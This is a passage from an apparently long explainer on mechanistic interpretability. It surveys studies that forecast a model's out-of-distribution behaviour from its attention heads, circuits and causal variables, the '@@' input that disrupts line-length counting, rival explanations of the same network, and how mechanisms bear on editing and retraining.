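When the predictors could learn from other networks trained with the same settings, the settings alone gave better forecasts than the internals alone. The internals still added information, because among networks with the same depth and weight decay, those with hierarchical heads tended to follow the nesting rule more closely. For new combinations of settings, the settings alone did little better than chance, and the internals did better. Forecasting for a large language model is more like this second case, since nobody trains dozens of copies of one.

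The attention statistics did about as well as the hierarchical heads, so the forecast didn't depend on understanding what the heads track. Still, the result suggests that, at least for small networks, Lee and colleagues are too harsh in saying that attention patterns fail the standard of prediction altogether.

### Heads that suppress the rule they predict

If hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, disabling them should make a network worse at following that rule. The researchers tested this by forcing every head to attend equally to all earlier positions.

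The result depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to violations. *Sign-matching* heads do so only if the whole string has more closing than opening parentheses, and otherwise attend more to the other positions. As expected, ablation made networks with violation-detecting heads follow the nesting rule less often on the new strings. But it made networks with sign-matching heads follow the rule more often, so these heads had been interfering with the rule even though they indicated its presence. Ablating one head at a time gave the same pattern, as did replacing each head's attention with its average.

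This result, however, comes from sorting heads by their behaviour on the new strings, while the forecast sorts them by their behaviour on familiar ones. A quarter of the heads that were sign-matching on familiar strings switched to favouring violations on the new ones. When the researchers sorted heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, ablating either type tended to reduce nesting. The heads that most clearly worked against the rule are therefore not quite the same heads as those behind the forecast.

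Ablation also affected the two kinds of input very differently. It lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and a network's change on familiar strings only weakly predicted its change on new ones (correlation 0.24). Someone who ablated the heads and tested only familiar strings would have concluded that attention patterns hardly matter. The researchers suggest that the networks contain backup circuits that compensate for the loss on familiar strings but become unreliable on new ones. If so, an ablation that changes nothing on familiar inputs is weak evidence against a proposed mechanism.

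### English questions

The same study trained 79 larger transformers to turn statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a model has to produce "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" It can do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. These are the same word in every training sentence, but they differ in "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?"

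This time the forecast was that a model would use the main-clause rule on new sentences if it had a head in its first three layers that put over 20% of its attention on the main clause's auxiliary in at least 80% of familiar sentences. Of the 79 models, 59 had such a head, and the forecast had a precision of 0.76 and a recall of 0.85.

These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models favoured the main-clause rule. Predicting that rule for every model would therefore have been right 67% of the time. The forecast from the heads was right about 72% of the time, a small improvement with no obvious cause. In the familiar sentences the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a head that attends to it there could be part of a mechanism for either rule. Ablating these heads had almost no effect on new sentences and none on familiar ones.

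### Will the answer be right?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, predicted whether a language model would answer unfamiliar prompts correctly. They worked mainly with Llama 3 8B, a model in practical use. For each task, they took an algorithm from earlier research and used distributed alignment search to find the part of the activations that holds each of the algorithm's variables.

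Their main method, *counterfactual simulation*, tests whether the new prompt has set a variable properly:

1. Run the model on the new prompt, and record its answer and the activations that hold the variable.
2. Insert those activations into runs on several familiar prompts that the model answers correctly.
3. Check how reliably the model now gives the answers that the algorithm predicts for the inserted value.

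In indirect object identification (IOI), for example, the variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. Suppose the new prompt is in another language and the model answers with the first name. If inserting the variable's value from that prompt into familiar English sentences also makes the model answer with the first name, the new prompt has probably triggered the usual mechanism, and the model's answer to it is probably right.

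The second method, *value probing*, takes less computation. It trains a classifier on familiar prompts to read the variable's value from the model's activations, and uses the classifier's confidence on a new prompt to predict whether the model will answer correctly. If the activations fall between two values, the model's answer is more likely to be wrong.

Huang and colleagues tried both methods on five tasks: IOI, judging whether a price lies within a range, the facts in *RAVEL*, the multiple-choice exam MMLU, and the instruction-following task UnlearnHP. They changed each task's prompts in two ways that made the model less accurate, such as replacing dollars with lira or adding distracting text. Half the answers in each test set were wrong. The table shows the AUROC of the best version of each method for one change per task.

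| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe on other activations | Probe on causal variable | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prices, new currency | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IOI, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| *RAVEL*, new examples in prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.65 | 0.93 |
| MMLU, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
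| UnlearnHP, rephrased | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on 8 of the 10 changes and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. Value probing was less consistent and often did worse than the model's confidence.

The two columns of probes show most directly what causal knowledge adds, because the probes are trained the same way to predict correctness and differ only in which activations they read. Reading the causal variable helped a lot for IOI but not at all for MMLU and UnlearnHP, where researchers know only part of the mechanism. Testing only on familiar prompts would not have shown which probe to trust, because the probes on the causal variable and on the last token of the prompt both scored about 0.96 on the original price questions. With the new currency, they scored 0.69 and 0.63 respectively.

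Variables that scored higher in interchange interventions generally also predicted correctness better, but not when scores were close to perfect. Some activations in early layers had strong causal effects but predicted correctness poorly. The model probably computes those variables correctly whether or not its final answer is right, so checking them does little to predict errors that arise later.

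These forecasts use more information than the bracket forecasts. The bracket study examined networks only on familiar strings, whereas counterfactual simulation has to run the model on the new prompt and record its answer. A developer can use the simulation to flag an answer as unreliable, but not to predict which kinds of prompt will produce unreliable answers.

### Inputs built to mislead a model

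An explanation can sometimes suggest a new input on which a model should behave oddly. A simple example is a pair of small transformers trained on strings in which a block of six random letters occurs four times in a row. One had two layers, and the other had one layer with a modification that let it form induction heads. Their losses on test strings were similar, at 1.40 and 1.24, but their weights and attention patterns suggested different algorithms. The one-layer network seemed to copy from the most recent block, and the two-layer network from the first place where the next letter had occurred.

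These algorithms give the same answer on the usual strings, because all the blocks are identical. On a string that begins with two different blocks, such as XYZRSTABCDEF, the two-layer network should continue with XYZRST and the one-layer network with ABCDEF. The two-layer network's loss was 0.73 if the string continued with the first block and 6.42 if it continued with the second. For the one-layer network, the losses were 0.99 and 0.73. Both predictions were right, although the second only by a small margin.

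The weights also suggested a weakness on strings of the usual kind. Both networks had learned to avoid giving the same letter twice in a row, which is nearly always sensible with random letters. They should therefore do badly on strings like AABBCC, and both had a loss of 2.31 on them.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) found a similar weakness in a model's circuit for counting brackets. The circuit represents nesting depth as a feature's average activation over the context. If each open bracket adds 1 to the total, two open brackets among 20 tokens average 0.1, the same as one among 10. Longer lists should therefore make the model underestimate the depth. The full model did fail to close brackets correctly on longer lists, so the weakness was not limited to the isolated circuit.

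In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) misled a much larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, while studying how it decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than characters, so it has to compute how many characters the current line contains. Some attention heads add up the lengths of the tokens since the last line break. Others compare this count with the width of earlier lines to estimate the remaining space, and the model starts a new line if the next word won't fit.

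The researchers found that some counting heads normally attend from one line break to the previous one, but attend to the symbols "@@" instead in records of changes to computer code. These symbols mark a place where it can make sense to start counting. If the account of counting is right, putting "@@" into ordinary prose should disrupt the count.

They tested this on a sentence whose next word, "aluminum", was too long for the line. The model originally gave a line break a probability of 0.79. After the researchers inserted "@@" without changing the length of the line, the model no longer predicted a line break, and the heads divided their attention between the previous line break and the "@@". The same trick worked when they asked the model directly which of two pieces of text was shorter.

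Any odd pair of characters might have had this effect, so Gurnee and colleagues inserted 180 other pairs in the same places. Most lowered the probability of a line break only moderately, and the line break usually remained the top prediction. A few disrupted the prediction substantially, and most of those also come from code or serve as separators. Pairs that drew more attention from the counting heads tended to disrupt it more, which supports the proposed mechanism better than the effect of "@@" alone. But the idea of testing "@@" came from observing the heads on code, and an account of counting built only from prose would not have singled it out.

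### Forecasts on larger models

In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, de Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) gave 13 language models, with 0.6 to 32 billion weights, the same sums in digits and in words. Median accuracy was 87% for digits, 36% for English words, 18% for Spanish and 7% for Italian. For each model, they found the 1% of units that mattered most for sums in digits, then asked whether use of these units predicted success with words.

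Models whose circuits for digits and English words shared more units did better in English (a correlation of 0.75). The correlation was 0.58 for Spanish and not statistically significant for Italian. These figures are rough because they come from only 13 models. The digit circuit also helped predict which individual sums a model would get right. The answer to a sum in words was almost always wrong when the sum barely engaged this circuit, and more likely to be right, though still uncertain, when it engaged the circuit strongly. Swapping activations directly gave similar results, and randomly chosen units predicted much less.

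However, de Varda and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, a baseline that uses no internals, the model's uncertainty about its next token, predicted correctness at least as well as the circuit. In English, the circuit accounted for 11% of the variation in correctness and uncertainty for 12%. The figures were 5% and 20% in Spanish, and 6% and 11% in Italian. The circuit still added some information that uncertainty did not contain, and it matched or beat probes trained on thousands of labelled examples. The researchers say they have no theory of why the circuit predicts correctness. They know which units the two formats share but not what those units compute, so the forecast rests on a correlation rather than an algorithm.

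Predicting the particular mistake a model will make is harder still. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) tested circuits on IOI and other tasks. The circuits found by hand, and most of those found automatically, reproduced a model's correct answers much better than its specific errors. Such a circuit may explain how a model succeeds, but it lacks some of the computation that leads to failure. Adding missing parts to one IOI circuit recovered some of the errors, though the study doesn't offer a general method for doing this.

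*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf et al., 2026) announced a competition for predictions of this kind on olympiad mathematics. Each entry receives a problem that a model has solved and must predict whether the model will still succeed when the problem changes, for instance when a triangle has different side lengths. The test problems are secret and submissions are limited, so entrants have little chance to tune their methods to the answers. In a trial with one 8-billion-parameter model, where guessing would be right 50% of the time, a probe on the model's activations was right 58% of the time and a classifier based on its uncertainty while reasoning was right 69% of the time. Both figures varied by 7 to 10 points, so the ranking of the two methods could still change.

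## Can an explanation predict correctly and still get the mechanism wrong?

It can, because different procedures can give the same answer to every question. To multiply 12 by 13, we can add up thirteen 12s. We can also add the two numbers (25), subtract one from the other (1), square both results (625 and 1) and divide the difference between the squares by 4, which also gives 156. Both methods work for any two whole numbers, so if a network uses one and an explanation describes the other, the explanation predicts every output correctly, and testing it on new inputs won't reveal the mistake.

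Comparing intermediate values can distinguish methods that give the same answer. A third method for calculating 12 × 13 doubles 12 repeatedly, then adds the multiples it needs. Since 13 = 1 + 4 + 8, it adds 12, 48 and 96.

| Method | Values on the way to 156 |
| --- | --- |
| Repeated addition | 12, 24, 36, 48, 60, …, 144 |
| Doubling | 12, 24, 48, 96, 60 |
| Squares | 25, 1, 625, 624 |

Finding 24 and 48 in the network's activations would count against the squares method but fit the other two. Finding 36 as well would favour repeated addition, because doubling never produces it. We can also change a value and let the network finish. If we replace 24 with 25, repeated addition carries the extra 1 forward and gives 157. Doubling turns 25 into 50 and then 100, and gives 12 + 50 + 100 = 162.

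Each comparison rules out some methods, but only among those we have thought of. A fourth method might also produce 24, 36 and 48 and respond to the change in the same way.

### Many explanations of one small network

In 2025, Méloux and colleagues looked for rival explanations in networks small enough to check every candidate. They trained the networks on true-or-false functions and tried both usual strategies: finding a circuit and working out what it computes, and choosing an algorithm and looking for it in the network. According to a summary by Bayat Makou and colleagues, several circuits reproduced the network without error, single circuits had several interpretations, and several algorithms passed the causal test on the same network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

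One circuit can have two interpretations. Take a neuron that is active exactly when both of its inputs are active. If "active" means true, the neuron computes AND. If "active" means false, the neuron's output is true whenever at least one input is true, so it computes OR. Both interpretations predict the neuron's activity perfectly. They could be considered the same explanation in different words, but that isn't so for two circuits made of different neurons.

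A 2026 series of posts examined which tests can distinguish between circuits that give the same outputs, using a small network that computes the XOR of two true-or-false inputs. Several subcircuits matched the network on all four possible inputs. Two of the best, numbered 34 and 44, also behaved like the network on noisy inputs and on inputs far outside the usual range, such as 10 in place of 1, so outputs alone could not distinguish them.

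*Poking and Editing the Circuits*, the third post, therefore changed the activations of individual neurons. If a neuron belongs to the subcircuit, changing it should affect the subcircuit and the full network in the same way. If it lies outside, changing it should make no difference to the network's answer. With changes inside the subcircuit that stayed within the normal range, number 34 tracked the network slightly better than number 44. Extreme changes inside the subcircuit were uninformative, probably because the neurons' outputs level off at high values and nearly every subcircuit passed. Changes outside the subcircuit had little effect within the normal range, but extreme ones broke both candidates, so the excluded neurons were not irrelevant after all. (The network never reaches such extreme values by itself, so this failure counts less against an account of its normal computation.)

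The next post, *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, swapped whole sets of activations between two inputs. Swapping the activations inside the subcircuit didn't single out one explanation, because several subcircuits got perfect scores. The post then swapped the activations outside the subcircuit. If the subcircuit is the whole explanation, this shouldn't change the answer when the subcircuit has the original input, or restore the answer when the subcircuit has the wrong input. Subcircuit 34 scored highest on both tests.

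That settled which neurons to keep but not which connections. Number 34 has several versions with the same neurons but different connections, and they all scored the same. Each new kind of test reduced the number of candidates, but more than one remained, even in a network small enough to draw on a page.

### Interchangeable neurons in language models

Larger networks have rival explanations too. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) begins with a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire. The language model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". When Goodfire removed a group of 18 neurons, the model answered "Simba", while removing 18 random neurons changed little. The group clearly affected the answer, but a different group might have affected it just as much.

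Yavuz tested this on three smaller models with two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and then to Paris. For each question, he selected 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from the first step alone. This made the model prefer the first step's answer to the final answer in 28 of 32 cases. Replacing random neurons never had this effect. He then repeated the test for all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12.

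The smallest subset of the 12 neurons that changed the answer had between one and eight neurons, depending on the question. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neurons in common each changed the answer. Two researchers could therefore have found different subsets and each reported theirs as the place where the model holds the intermediate answer.

These subsets could all be parts of one mechanism, because the effects of the neurons in a group roughly added up. Suppose each of 12 neurons pushes the answer by one unit and four units are enough to change it. Any of the 495 possible sets of four would then work, even though all 12 neurons form one mechanism. This would also help explain why separate subsets were more common when the model had only a small preference for the right answer, since a smaller preference takes fewer neurons to overturn. They existed in 13 of 15 such cases, and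 in 4 of 13 where the preference was larger. Yavuz chose the dividing line between small and larger preferences after seeing some of the results, so the pattern needs checking on new questions.

Another of his experiments is the closest example of a correct prediction from a wrong mechanism. Qwen3-0.6B answered questions about capitals by choosing between two cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero cut its preference for the right answer by 27%, and by 24% on ten new questions. Anyone who believed these neurons hold the name of the capital would have predicted both results. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other countries changed almost nothing. Their activations are nearly the same for every question, so they seem to supply a constant signal the model needs rather than the capital itself.

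Hu and colleagues describe this as the difference between causal relevance and causal role. For example, suddenly silencing one region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song, but permanent damage to the same region disrupts it only temporarily. The sudden silencing also disturbs regions downstream, so its effect doesn't reveal what the silenced region does. Hu and colleagues recommend first stating what operation a component performs, and then predicting where an intervention should have an effect, which quantities should change and which should stay the same. If the explanation of the capital neurons were right, swapping in another country's values would have changed the answer, but it didn't.

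Different circuits for one task may also do different jobs. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that their circuits did the same job, and suggest that the results of Méloux and colleagues therefore extend to models with up to 1.4 billion weights. But *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), which varied researchers' choices of method, reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable.

### When are two explanations equivalent?

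If many circuits can carry out the same algorithm, comparing algorithms may be better than comparing circuits. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) proposes that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By this standard, the AND and OR readings of a neuron are equivalent if researchers are free to choose what "active" means.

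Nobody can list every network that implements an algorithm, so Sun and Toneva estimate equivalence from samples. To compare networks 1 and 2, they do the following:

1. They make variants of each network by changing components outside its circuit, which should leave its algorithm intact.
2. They check whether a variant of network 1 has internal states closer to those of another variant of network 1 or to those of network 2. Two networks count as close if a linear function can translate the states of one into those of the other.
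3. They repeat the comparison starting from network 2, and then run many such rounds.

If the networks share an algorithm, a variant should be closer to its own family only about half the time. If they don't, it should be closer to its own family nearly always. The score, called *congruity*, is

1 − |s/n − 1|

where n is the number of rounds and s is the number of comparisons in which the variant was closer to its own family. Each round has two comparisons. If s is 110 after 100 rounds, congruity is 0.9. If s is 190, it is 0.1.

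They tested the score on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for this task, four that sort the list and two that count, and made 100 networks for each one. All 600 networks were right at least 96% of the time, so their outputs were nearly the same. Networks with the same algorithm had high congruity. Average congruity was 0.43 between networks with different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting networks and counting networks.

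The method also separated language models that earlier research had found to use different circuits for indirect object identification (IOI). Average congruity was 0.73 within the Pythia family and 0.92 within the GPT-2 family, but 0.13 between the two families, even though models from both can complete the sentence with "Mary". If a Pythia model with 160 million weights uses the same algorithm as one with 2.8 billion, researchers could study the smaller model and apply what they learn to the larger one.

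Congruity doesn't identify the shared algorithm. It also depends on having found the right circuit, because changing a component that matters would alter the algorithm in the variants. Middling scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-2's circuit for naming parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48 with its general next-token prediction, slightly higher than the congruity between two different ways of sorting a list.

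Whether two networks share a mechanism also depends on how much detail the explanation includes. Sun and Toneva consider two extremes. If the interpretation is the complete circuit, only that circuit implements it, and no two different networks are equivalent. If the interpretation is only "receives this input and gives that output", every network with the right outputs implements it, and repeated addition counts as equivalent to doubling. Claims about mechanisms lie between these extremes, so researchers have to specify the level of detail at which they expect two networks to match.

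Some levels are more stable than others. Hu and colleagues point to studies in which the algorithm stayed fairly constant during training while the components that carried it out changed. They also point to sparse autoencoders whose individual features differed between runs, although together the features covered the same part of the activation space. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) prove a related result about concepts that occupy several coordinates, which they call blocks.

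For example, suppose one network stores an object's position as (x, y) and another stores it as (x + y, x − y). The second network stores an object at (3, 1) as (4, 2). To move the object to (5, 1), we change one coordinate in the first network, but in the second we have to change both, to (6, 4). Changing only the first coordinate in the second network would move the object both sideways and up. Zaghw and colleagues show that edits to complete blocks of coordinates keep their meaning under any reversible change of coordinates within a block, provided we update the translation between blocks and concepts. In a small synthetic experiment, they transferred such edits between separately trained autoencoders with approximately the intended effects. An explanation in terms of blocks can therefore be right about both networks even though no single coordinate means the same thing in both.

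### Do the steps matter if the predictions are right?

Researchers disagree about this. In a discussion of the cross-layer transcoder that turned a two-step computation into a lookup table, one side argued that unfaithful circuits matter only if they lead to wrong predictions on out-of-distribution inputs. The other side argued that faithfulness requires more than correct predictions, because two models can multiply arbitrary numbers correctly by different methods.

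The disagreement narrows once we ask which predictions count. Two explanations that agree on every output can still disagree about what happens when we change an activation, as repeated addition and doubling do when we replace 24 with 25. Someone who includes such changes among the predictions already requires much of what the opposing view demands. What remains is the case in which two accounts agree on every output and every possible intervention, and it isn't obvious that these describe different mechanisms at all. (The interventions have to be ones that both accounts describe in the same terms. The theorem on unrestricted maps shows what happens if each account may choose its own translation.)

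Geiger and colleagues take a third position. They think a good explanation should be a compact description of the system's *competence*, meaning what it can do in general, that lets us predict what it will do in new circumstances. If we only wanted to explain one fixed set of inputs and outputs for one network at one time, an algorithm that matches the network causally would, in their view, be about all we could ask for. But they argue that we almost never want only that, and that we usually can't list everything that belongs to a task.

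On this view, the most accurate account isn't always the best one. Suppose a network compares pairs of objects correctly except for one pair, which it wrongly treats as equal. An algorithm that includes this exception matches the network perfectly, but Geiger and colleagues suggest that the simpler algorithm without it may still explain more, because it lets us describe the exception as an error. If the larger system tends to correct such errors, the simpler algorithm also describes what the network is moving toward. The same could be true of the digit network with five stored mistakes. The rule alone predicts fewer of the network's current answers, but it may better predict its answers after more training on correct sums.

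It is less clear why a compact description should also correctly describe the steps a system takes. Geiger and colleagues argue that the principles that describe a task briefly may well be the ones an effective learner uses to generalize, and they cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to favour short descriptions when they learn. This is a reason to prefer a rule to a table, but it doesn't help much in choosing between repeated addition and doubling, since both are short and work for all numbers.

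Instrumentalists judge an explanation by its usefulness, so they can accept a *signature*, an internal sign that accompanies a behaviour without causing it. Similarly, a falling barometer reading predicts a storm, even though moving the needle doesn't affect the weather. The attention heads that indicated which bracket rule a network would follow were partly signatures, since ablating some of them made networks follow the rule more closely. A signature may be enough for a developer who only wants to know which outputs to check. But it has to be tested again whenever the model or the inputs change, because the explanation doesn't show why the sign and the behaviour occur together.

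### Edits and further training

Whether a signature causes the behaviour it predicts matters most when someone plans to change the network. If a developer removes a signature that isn't a cause, hoping to remove the behaviour, the behaviour will remain and the developer will have lost the warning sign. Removing a real cause can also fail. If two separate groups of neurons can each produce a behaviour, disabling the one that researchers found may leave the other in place.

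The effects of editing a network also depend on how it computes its answers. Suppose two networks add pairs of digits and return the last digit of the sum, one by looking up 100 stored answers and the other by doing the addition. To make the first return 0 for 3+4, we can change one entry and leave the other 99 answers alone. The second has no such entry, so we would have to add an exception, or alter the rule and risk changing other sums. The explanation "add the digits and keep the last digit of the sum" predicts both networks perfectly before the edit, but it is a good guide to the edit's effects only for the network that does the addition.

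Further training could likewise make the two networks behave differently. Suppose we retrain both to return the last digit of the sum plus 1, using only 20 of the 100 pairs. The network that adds could learn this with one change at the end of its computation, which would also correct the other 80 answers. The network that stores answers could overwrite those 20 and leave the rest unchanged. Training might find a different solution in either network, so knowing how each one computes its answers doesn't guarantee a correct prediction. But someone who knows only that the two networks give the same outputs has no reason to expect them to differ after retraining.
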